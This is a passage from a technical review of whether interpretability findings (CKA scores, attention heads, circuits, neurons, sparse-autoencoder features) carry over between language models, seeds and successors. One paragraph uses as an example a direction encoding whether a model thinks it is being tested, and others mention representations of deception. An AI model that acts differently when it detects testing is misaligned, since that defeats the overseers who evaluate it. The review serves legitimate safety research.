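In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) questioned both the tree measure and the correction. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the six-word example, the trees share three of their five links, and all three are nearest-neighbour links. In the real models, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the overlap with k = 1 and is weak evidence of global agreement.

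Their argument about the correction rests on the chance level of CKA, which varies between layers and is higher in layers whose activations spread over more dimensions. When researchers correct the best score over all layers, the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that produced the best score. For example, if a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, its corrected score is 0.38. If a larger model has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45, its corrected score is 0.27, so it looks less aligned than the small model despite its higher raw score.

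Shi and colleagues found this effect in real models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

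When they instead fixed the layer in advance, using either the middle or the final layer, the trend kept its sign after correction in all four families. The correction also changed the trends in debiased CKA, a variant with a chance level of zero, by at most 0.06. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because their own results are fragile too. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. They had also predicted that correcting each pair of layers before taking the best score would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed the trend. More worryingly, the trends can depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values, and without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend halfway up the network went from 0.70 to −1.00 for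 CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The neighbour overlap trend had survived Gröger and colleagues' correction.

### Agreement between language models

Most of this dispute is about images and captions, but the successor of a language model is usually another language model. The dispute is also about whether agreement grows as models improve, but someone with a finding about an old model needs to know how closely its representations match the new model's.

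Different language models clearly have a good deal in common in how they represent words. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, they found the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, then compared how these directions were arranged in different models. In late layers, debiased CKA between families averaged 0.78, against 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The vectors that models use to score words at the output gave 0.64 on their own, so much of this agreement doesn't depend on the layers between the given layer and the output. Agreement rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, so making successors larger may not make them any more alike.

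*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.71 between five models of about a billion parameters, each trained on a single language. The shuffled baseline was 0.18.

Agreement on fine detail is less certain. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models by correlating the ranks of the distances between sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. This does not necessarily contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis, because Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement grows with capability, while Wu and Khosla asked which kind is stronger within a given pair of models. Ranking distances among close neighbours is also a harder test than picking out the same neighbours. Even so, Koepke and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in how six language models ordered captions of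 images in the same category. Wu and Khosla's set included older models such as GPT-2, which may explain part of the difference.

These studies mostly compare models from different developers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) excludes pairs from the same family because such models have similar training data and developers often distil one from another, which makes the trends impossible to interpret. Excluding them is sensible when testing whether all models converge, but a successor often comes from the same developer as its predecessor and learns from similar data. Comparisons across families therefore probably understate how much the two resemble each other.

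### What a high score leaves open

CKA and neighbour overlap ignore rotations, so both can be 1 even when a probe built for the old model would read the wrong direction in its successor. A high score suggests that some map exists between the two models' representations, but researchers still have to find it before they can reuse the probe.

CKA also gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. For example, the old model's activations might vary along two independent directions, with a variance of 10 along the first and 1 along the second, and the second might encode whether the model thinks it is being tested. If the successor has only the first direction, CKA is still 100 / (√101 × 10), or 0.995, even though the feature that a safety researcher cares about has disappeared. Koepke and colleagues found that just three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA between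 real vision and language models.

Scores also depend on the choice of inputs. Wu and Khosla gave one model sentences such as "The president advised the doctor" and the other the same sentences with the roles swapped. Agreement barely fell, so on these inputs it must have come largely from the shared words. When they changed "nobody" to "a person", agreement dropped from 0.43 to 0.18. A high score on ordinary web text is therefore poor evidence that two models represent deception or refusal alike, unless the inputs vary in those respects.

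A feature that responds to the same inputs in both models may still represent something different in each. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that covariance-based measures cannot determine which of several co-occurring things a representation is about. Olah and colleagues had this problem with fur and dogs' bodies. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) notes that features that share neurons can also distort the scores.

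Inferring similar circuits from similar activations is even less secure, because a kernel describes the activations at one layer, and different computations can produce the same activations. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, cite a proof that similarity of representation and similarity of function can diverge completely. They also compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems, dividing each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Murphy and Brostow found the opposite pattern, with agreement rising through the layers, but they compared directions for single words rather than activations on reasoning problems.

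Usama and Chang then applied each model's correctness probe to the other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probes used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, so the models seem to make little use of the information the probes read.

They did not correct their CKA scores for chance, and some scores came from only about 200 problems, far fewer than the number of dimensions, so the scores need some caution. In one comparison, untrained networks scored 0.864 with each other, while trained ones scored 0.612. Chance may explain part of the untrained networks' high score. But networks of similar design may also transform the same inputs in similar ways before any training, and shuffling the inputs would not correct for this.

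## What recurs when the same model is trained again

Similarity scores usually compare models that differ in several ways at once, so a low score doesn't show which difference is responsible. Repeated training removes most of these differences because researchers keep the architecture and data fixed and change only the random seed, the number from which the computer generates the starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, assume that this is the smallest possible change to a model, so agreement between seeds gives a rough upper limit on agreement after larger changes.

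A finding that doesn't hold across random seeds is therefore unlikely to hold for a successor trained from scratch on new data. It could still hold for a successor whose training starts from the old weights. Some studies also vary model size, which is a slightly harder test.

Models trained from different random seeds differ even in their predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that such models give to the next token. After an initial phase of uniform predictions, the models became sharply more alike, then sharply less alike. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, and this happened faster as size increased, but the smaller ones never recovered their agreement. Most seed studies use small models because they take less compute to train, so they may understate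 how much large models agree.

### Regular in time, irregular in place

Trott tested the previous-token head because it is so simple that, if any findings generalise, this one should. He used Pythia, a family of open models whose training checkpoints are public, and took nine seeds of each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). At 16 points in training, he ran each of the 36 models on sentences from ten English stories, calculated the previous-token score R for every head, and recorded the model's highest score.

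The resulting curves were nearly the same for every model. Heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared at around 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens), less than 1% of the way through training. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 across sizes. In larger models, the curves rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and the best heads reached higher scores.

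These correlations are a little less impressive than they look, because any two curves that stay flat, rise once at about the same time and remain high will correlate strongly. Most of the checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps, each at about twice the step count of the one before, so they show when the rise began only to within about a factor of two. That is still close agreement in a run of 143,000 steps.

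Position was much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, Trott found only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. Layer numbers therefore carried over only loosely, even though they had a better chance of carrying over than head numbers.

Trott measured only attention patterns, but *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) also intervened on attention heads. It used ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and measured how well the distance between a model's two vectors for the noun predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. In the standard Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from the noun to the word before it. Disabling these heads' attention worsened the predictions more than disabling two other heads in the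 same layer did.

Rivière and Trott then repeated the attention measurements, but not the ablations, on nine other seeds. The largest changes always came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that attended most to the modifier was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. These repeats probably don't independently confirm the earlier result, because the modifier always came directly before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would score well. When they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the standard model attended mainly to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly".

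Some heads in the larger Pythia-410M found the disambiguating word even when it was further away or a different part of speech. No head in the 14-million-parameter model could handle both changes. Disabling the chosen heads had about one-thirtieth as much effect in the larger model, possibly because other heads did similar work. The timing of the mechanism thus carried over to the larger model better than the description of what its heads do.

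### Induction heads and whole circuits

Researchers had already seen this regular timing in induction heads. Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by showing models a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads helped repeat it. The heads formed after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. During the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of the loss), and was about the same in models of very different sizes.

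Olsson and colleagues also tested why the heads form. One-layer models never develop them, because an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The researchers altered the architecture so that every head could blend each token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too, and deeper models acquired it earlier. For predicting what a successor will contain, this is more useful than another replication, because it identifies something that the mechanism depends on. The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strong only for small models, where ablating them greatly reduced it. For large models it is mostly correlational.

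Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extended the question to whole circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training, comparing model sizes and training stages rather than random seeds. One of their four tasks was the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. The attention heads that copy the right name to the output appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size that learned the task.

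After that, individual heads changed function. In Pythia-160M, head (4,6) began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Head (5,9), which helped continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this role near the end of training, just as head (11,0) gained it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. A description of what a head does can therefore become outdated within a single training run.

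The algorithm was more stable than the heads that implemented it. Tigges and colleagues divided the name-completion circuit into three steps: some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group makes the remaining name score higher than the repeated one. For each step, they ablated the heads responsible and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the same later components. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and it didn't shift dramatically when heads changed roles.

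The three steps also recurred across model sizes, but some details did not. Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect repetition. Heads that suppress repeated words worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, so the circuit's size, 26 heads in GPT-2 small, depends on the model as well as the task. Tigges and colleagues warn that models may agree less on harder tasks, because those may permit a greater variety of algorithms.

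Some of the apparent change in circuits may also come from the method. To search so many checkpoints, Tigges and colleagues used a fast approximation called EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of each connection instead of testing it. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), this method finds significantly different circuits in the same model when researchers draw a new sample for the same task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which the results varied substantially between runs even on the same dataset. The evidence that heads changed function is less vulnerable to this problem because it comes from scoring each head's behaviour directly.

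### Few neurons recur

Individual neurons recur far less than attention heads do. Gurnee and colleagues took five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. The best of thousands of candidates will match fairly well by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly rotating the activations in each layer, and subtracted:

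excess = average over the other models of (best correlation − best correlation after rotation)

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compares models trained from different random seeds. It calls a neuron universal if its average correlation with its closest match in each of the other models exceeds a random baseline by more than 0.5, though it acknowledges that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) qualified. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

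The neurons that do recur are unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter and others to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating the recurring neurons significantly increased the models' loss, and that over 80% of them remained universal at later checkpoints.

A finding about an arbitrarily chosen neuron probably won't hold if the model is retrained with a different random seed. The two models may still represent the same things. If features are directions spread over many neurons, the models could share every feature and still have few matching neurons.

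### Small networks with several solutions

Researchers can't easily tell whether two language models use the same algorithm when nobody fully understands either. Small networks trained on mathematical tasks avoid this problem because researchers can work out the whole computation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings a and b, the network must name the reordering c that has the same effect as applying a and b in turn.

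They found that the networks use matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to every element a so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate answer the logit

logit(c) = trace of ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

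A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices. For reorderings of five objects, the simplest set assigns +1 to a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. Another set uses four-by-four matrices. Across 50 seeds, the networks most often learned two sets, typically these two, but some learned different sets or more than two. Chughtai and colleagues found the same general algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, with four seeds each and in two architectures. They concluded that the evidence supports weak universality but not strong universality. Some sets were much more common than others, however, so a researcher who had studied many seeds could have said which ones a new network would probably learn.

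Addition on a clock face is another of these tasks, and even there Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found more than one method. Their networks added whole numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Both methods place the numbers around a circle, with number a at the angle wa, where w is a fixed step. The "clock" method adds the two angles. The "pizza" method averages the two points instead. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls. The two methods give different logits:

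clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If a and b are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre, so the method fails. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but different sums. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensated by using several circles with different steps. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, and three gave 91.4%.

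This network had fixed attention, so it could not easily multiply its inputs as the clock method requires. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from each of the network's circles, and the clock formula about 75%. A similar network with ordinary attention used the clock method. Zhong and colleagues found sharp switches between methods as they varied the network's width and attention strength. These switches therefore come partly from changes in design, unlike the differences among the 50 seeds.

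Later work argues that the two methods are versions of the same method. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), each group of neurons in either kind of network favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and groups with different spacings overlap at the right answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also concludes that universality probably holds for this task, because the networks' logits tend to have the same geometric form.

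Both descriptions can be correct. The abstract one applies to more networks, but only the pizza formula can be used to predict which pairs of numbers will be difficult for a particular network. A developer who wants to predict a successor's mistakes may therefore need details that are less likely to carry over to it.

### When the instrument varies and the model does not

Sparse autoencoders have their own random seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's seed and retrained it on the same language model's activations, in the same order. An autoencoder has one vector for detecting each feature and another for writing it back. For each kind of vector, they paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings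 gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

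Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a much smaller case, in which researchers trained a 15-feature dictionary five times.

| Source | Language model | Features in dictionary | Agreement between seeds |
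|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | about 32,800 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | about 16,400 | 75% |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% |

The rows differ in dictionary size and in other ways, including the exact test for a match, but Paulo and Belrose found the same trend when they varied only the size. The autoencoder's design also matters. In the tests on GPT-2, almost all features from an older design reappeared, but that design reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training helped only up to a point, and after 10 billion tokens about 8% of features in the main design still reappeared in almost none of the other dictionaries.

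Gerasimov and colleagues found that these unstable features matter less than the stable ones. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. Together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary. Similarly, one dictionary might describe a plane with north and east axes and another with north-east and north-west axes, so that no axis matches even though the plane is the same.

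It is therefore easy to mistake a difference between dictionaries for a difference between models. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model, and a researcher trains one dictionary on the old version and one on the new. If 42% of the features matched, that wouldn't show that fine-tuning had replaced the rest, because Paulo and Belrose got the same figure for a model that had not changed. If the researcher trained a second dictionary on each version and found an overlap of 42% within each version, then 40% between versions would be little sign of change, but 20% would be good evidence of it.

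Using the same seed for both dictionaries may cause the opposite error. Google DeepMind started every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection from one seed. Paulo and Belrose think that another team's success in matching features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on that shared seed. A shared seed could likewise make an old model and its successor look more alike than they are.

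High-scoring descriptions do not rule out either error, since even random structure can produce them. Reappearance is a stricter test, because few features reappeared from seed to seed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights.

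## Whether different model families solve a task the same way

Models from different families, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, differ in architecture, tokenizer and training text as well as in random seed. Some components still recur across families. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 that increment, turning "Monday" into "Tuesday". But two models can contain the same type of head and combine it with the rest of the network differently. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) called the evidence on whether whole circuits recur mixed. It still is, partly because researchers have several ways of deciding that two circuits are the same.

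### How researchers find and compare circuits

To find a circuit, researchers usually pair each prompt with a contrasting one that has a different answer. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the contrasting prompt might have Mary do the giving. They estimate how much the output would change if a given connection carried its value from the contrasting prompt, average this score over all the prompts, and keep the connections with the highest scores. They then test whether this part of the model is enough by itself. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a standard measure:

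faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. G is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit switched to the contrasting prompt, and ∅ is the model with everything switched. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit and −4 for the fully switched model, faithfulness is 7/8, or about 0.88.

One way to compare two circuits is to divide the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. This works only when the same head number refers to corresponding heads in both circuits, which limits it to circuits within one model or in closely related models. Even within one model, some overlap is not specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits for different tasks share a core consisting mostly of MLP blocks. This core made up 38% to 61%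 of small circuits under one discovery method, but 11% to 31% under another.

Researchers can also compare function across models with the ablation test that Trott treats as the minimum standard, or check whether a circuit found on one set of prompts stays faithful on another.

All these comparisons depend on which contrasting prompts were chosen. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that different contrasts for the same task can produce systematically different circuits. Their method needs no contrasts. It computes how the model's loss on a task depends on its weights, repeats this for many paraphrases, and keeps what the results have in common. In GPT-2 small, the ten heads the method ranked highest all belonged to the circuit Wang and colleagues had found.

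### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers call the name-completion task indirect object identification, or IOI, because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022, duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position. Induction heads record the same information through a different mechanism. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to change the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The position of the first "John" mattered more in this step than the name itself.

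The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the model's logit gap. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, it should make more errors when the other name is repeated. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John".

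The account is incomplete, however. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, they found differences as large as 87% of the original logit gap. Because of the backup heads, knocking out every name mover reduced the gap by only 5%.

### The same types of head in three other models

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (June 2026), Xu looked for four of these head types in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3. Xu ran all three on the same 500 IOI prompts, and each gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on more than 99% of them.

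Xu selected heads by where they attend. A name-mover candidate, for example, attends more to the right name at the end of the prompt than to either mention of the subject. Xu then ablated each group of heads and counted how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Score before ablation | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
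|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. Pythia had the most selective name-mover candidate, a head that attended 20 times as much to the correct name as to either mention of the subject. Yet Pythia did slightly better without its five best candidates. Xu concludes that earlier layers have already computed the answer and that these heads only read it. Judging by attention patterns alone, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that Pythia uses GPT-2's mechanism.

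Xu's test may be too strict, though, because GPT-2's own name movers might have failed it, since other heads can back them up. Pythia shows signs of similar redundancy. When Xu ablated the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia's score fell by 53 points and the model favored the wrong name on average. Xu's result therefore need not contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers active in Pythia, because they measured how much the heads normally contribute, while Xu tested whether the model can do the task without them.

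Pythia's dependence on previous-token heads is harder to interpret. In the GPT-2 circuit, these heads provide input to the induction heads. But ablating Pythia's induction heads lowered its score by only one point, which suggests that Pythia isn't just using the same algorithm with a different emphasis. Xu's ablation of the previous-token heads didn't simply break the model, because it had no effect on a task about completing a range of years.

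The results also depend on what researchers measure. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changed its top predictions but cut the logit gap between the names from 3.95 to 0.95. OLMoE's low initial score is also misleading, because its top prediction was not a name on about 41% of prompts, even though it nearly always ranked the right name above the wrong one.

Xu repeated the experiment on three more tasks and reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model shared a most important group with a similar effect. This somewhat overstates the disagreement, because when the task was to remember which city a person lives in, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points.

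Xu also did not check whether the procedure would recover the original circuit in GPT-2 small. Xu left that model out of the comparison because it preferred the right name on only 57% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues had measured 99.3%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The studies used different prompts and scoring methods, but a gap this large needs an explanation. Each of Xu's models also comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between models could be due to random seeds.

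### Agreement within a family

Another 2026 study, *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, examined how models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Alibaba's Qwen models had a highly consistent circuit across sizes, in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. For this task, an analysis of one Qwen model is a reasonable guide to another, but a poor guide to a model from a different family. Qwen models share a developer and many design choices, and the study does not show which of these produces the consistency.

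In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) proposes that the differences between model families come from attention design. In Qwen2.5, groups of attention heads share their keys and values. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a single ablation did at least 80% of the possible damage in each of three Qwen2.5 models, while it took two to five ablations to do that much damage in three Pythia models.

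These counts are not equivalent, because disabling one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 affects six or seven heads at once. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical component was also in layer 0, which processes the raw input. Ablating that layer destroyed their recall of facts as well, so it may be necessary for almost every task. Xu found that removing five random heads from OLMo's layer 0 lowered scores on a sequence-continuation task by an average of 57.5 points. Venkatesh's control was a random head from a middle layer, which would not show whether removing random heads from layer 0 is just as harmful. The smallest Qwen2.5 model depended on layer 23 instead, so the location varied within the family. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and tokenizer, and that isolating the cause would require matched models trained with and without shared keys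 and values.

### Several mechanisms in one model

These comparisons assume that each model has one mechanism per task. Rai and colleagues tested this assumption in May 2026 with GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to IOI sentences, making them passive or replacing names with letters. For each pair of related variants, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other.

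| Task | Pairs | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating a sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, and every model had at least one such pair on IOI. When only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may include the other. Rai and colleagues also counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be small. But others were large, such as in Qwen2.5, where a circuit for finding the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

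A circuit with high faithfulness can still be a mixture of circuits for different tasks. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on the boxes task, and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mix of addition and boxes prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its connections were also in the addition circuit, the boxes circuit, or both.

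If one team studies GPT-2 with one set of sentences and another studies Pythia with a different set, any difference between the circuits they find may come from the sentences. Xu gave the three newer models identical prompts, which avoids this problem when comparing them with each other but not with the 2022 circuit. Prompts can greatly affect even basic performance. Pythia 1B had an average logit gap of 4.00 on Xu's prompts, while the slightly larger Pythia 1.4B averaged only 0.41 on Venkatesh's. To show that two families really differ, researchers would need to test several prompt variants in each model and find larger differences between the models than within them.

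Counting shared connections would not be a good substitute for these tests, because the median overlap was similar for pairs where neither circuit transferred (0.45) and pairs where both did (0.54).

### A common core beneath different circuits

Two circuits can also look different but carry the same information. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for a small set of directions in a model's activations that is both sufficient and necessary for a task. Schiffman puts the activations for many inputs in a matrix H and the sensitivity of the answer to each activation in a matrix J, then decomposes the product HJᵀ to find directions that both vary across inputs and affect the answer.

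In the simplest demonstration, Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with different seeds on sequences of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The models' weights were almost unrelated. Each model had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations, and these cores lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, but they matched with correlations of about 0.99 after a linear change of coordinates.

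Schiffman then studied IOI in six models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. Each had one core at the repeated name and another at the final token. The two cores together took up 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. Keeping only the cores preserved the preference for the right name. Reversing either one made the model choose the wrong name, and removing both brought performance close to chance.

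The link between the two cores was also similar across models. For each model, Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts how the final core responds to a change in the first. A model's own matrix explained 77% of the response on average. After the two models' activations were aligned, another model's matrix explained 60%, and with a shuffled alignment it explained none.

This finding is compatible with Xu's, because a core describes what information passes from the repeated name to the end of the sentence, and different heads could move the same information. The task itself may also require much of this core, since any model that solves IOI must detect which name occurred twice. Sharing a core is therefore a weaker similarity than sharing a circuit, although the core is enough to control the answer. Schiffman did not test Pythia, OLMo or OLMoE, so we don't know whether the models in which Xu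 found different heads share this core.

### What, where and how in code models

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, gives separate answers for three aspects of a circuit. The study compares two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and import statements. For each construct, Wilam wrote prompts that contain it but vary in everything else, and kept the neurons that were active on all of them. Call this set A. A second set, B, contains the neurons that are active when the keyword appears outside its usual role, for example in a comment. The share of neurons specific to the construct is then

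concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

where A \ B contains the neurons in A but not in B.

The constructs with the most specific circuitry were largely the same in Qwen and DeepSeek, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But this circuitry was in different layers. For both languages, the concept fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. The circuits also built up differently through the layers. For six simple Python keywords, including "import" and "break", Qwen's circuits had a sharp early peak in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grew steadily.

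Wilam concludes that a list of the concepts with dedicated circuitry in one model is a useful first guess for another, but that the right layer for any layer-specific tool must be found separately for each model. The study compared only two models, so it cannot show whether the differences come from training data, architecture or chance. Some may also come from the measurement, because Wilam used the same threshold for both models and every layer, counting a neuron as active if its activation exceeded 0.5 in magnitude, although typical activation sizes vary. In Qwen's late layers, almost every neuron passed this threshold.

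### When two models share an interpretation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) formally define agreement between models. An interpretation is a simplified causal description of a computation, such as the steps of the IOI algorithm, and an implementation is any network that the description fits. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. The definition is indirect because one circuit can fit several interpretations and one interpretation can fit many circuits, so comparing a single circuit from each model cannot settle whether they use the same algorithm.

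Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They alter parts of each model that lie outside its circuit, which produces variants with the same interpretation. They then check whether a variant of model 1 has activations closer to those of another variant of model 1 or to those of a variant of model 2, allowing for linear transformations. If both models share an interpretation, each outcome should occur about half the time. Let p₁ be the share of trials in which model 1's variants are closer to each other, and p₂ the same share for model 2. Then

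congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

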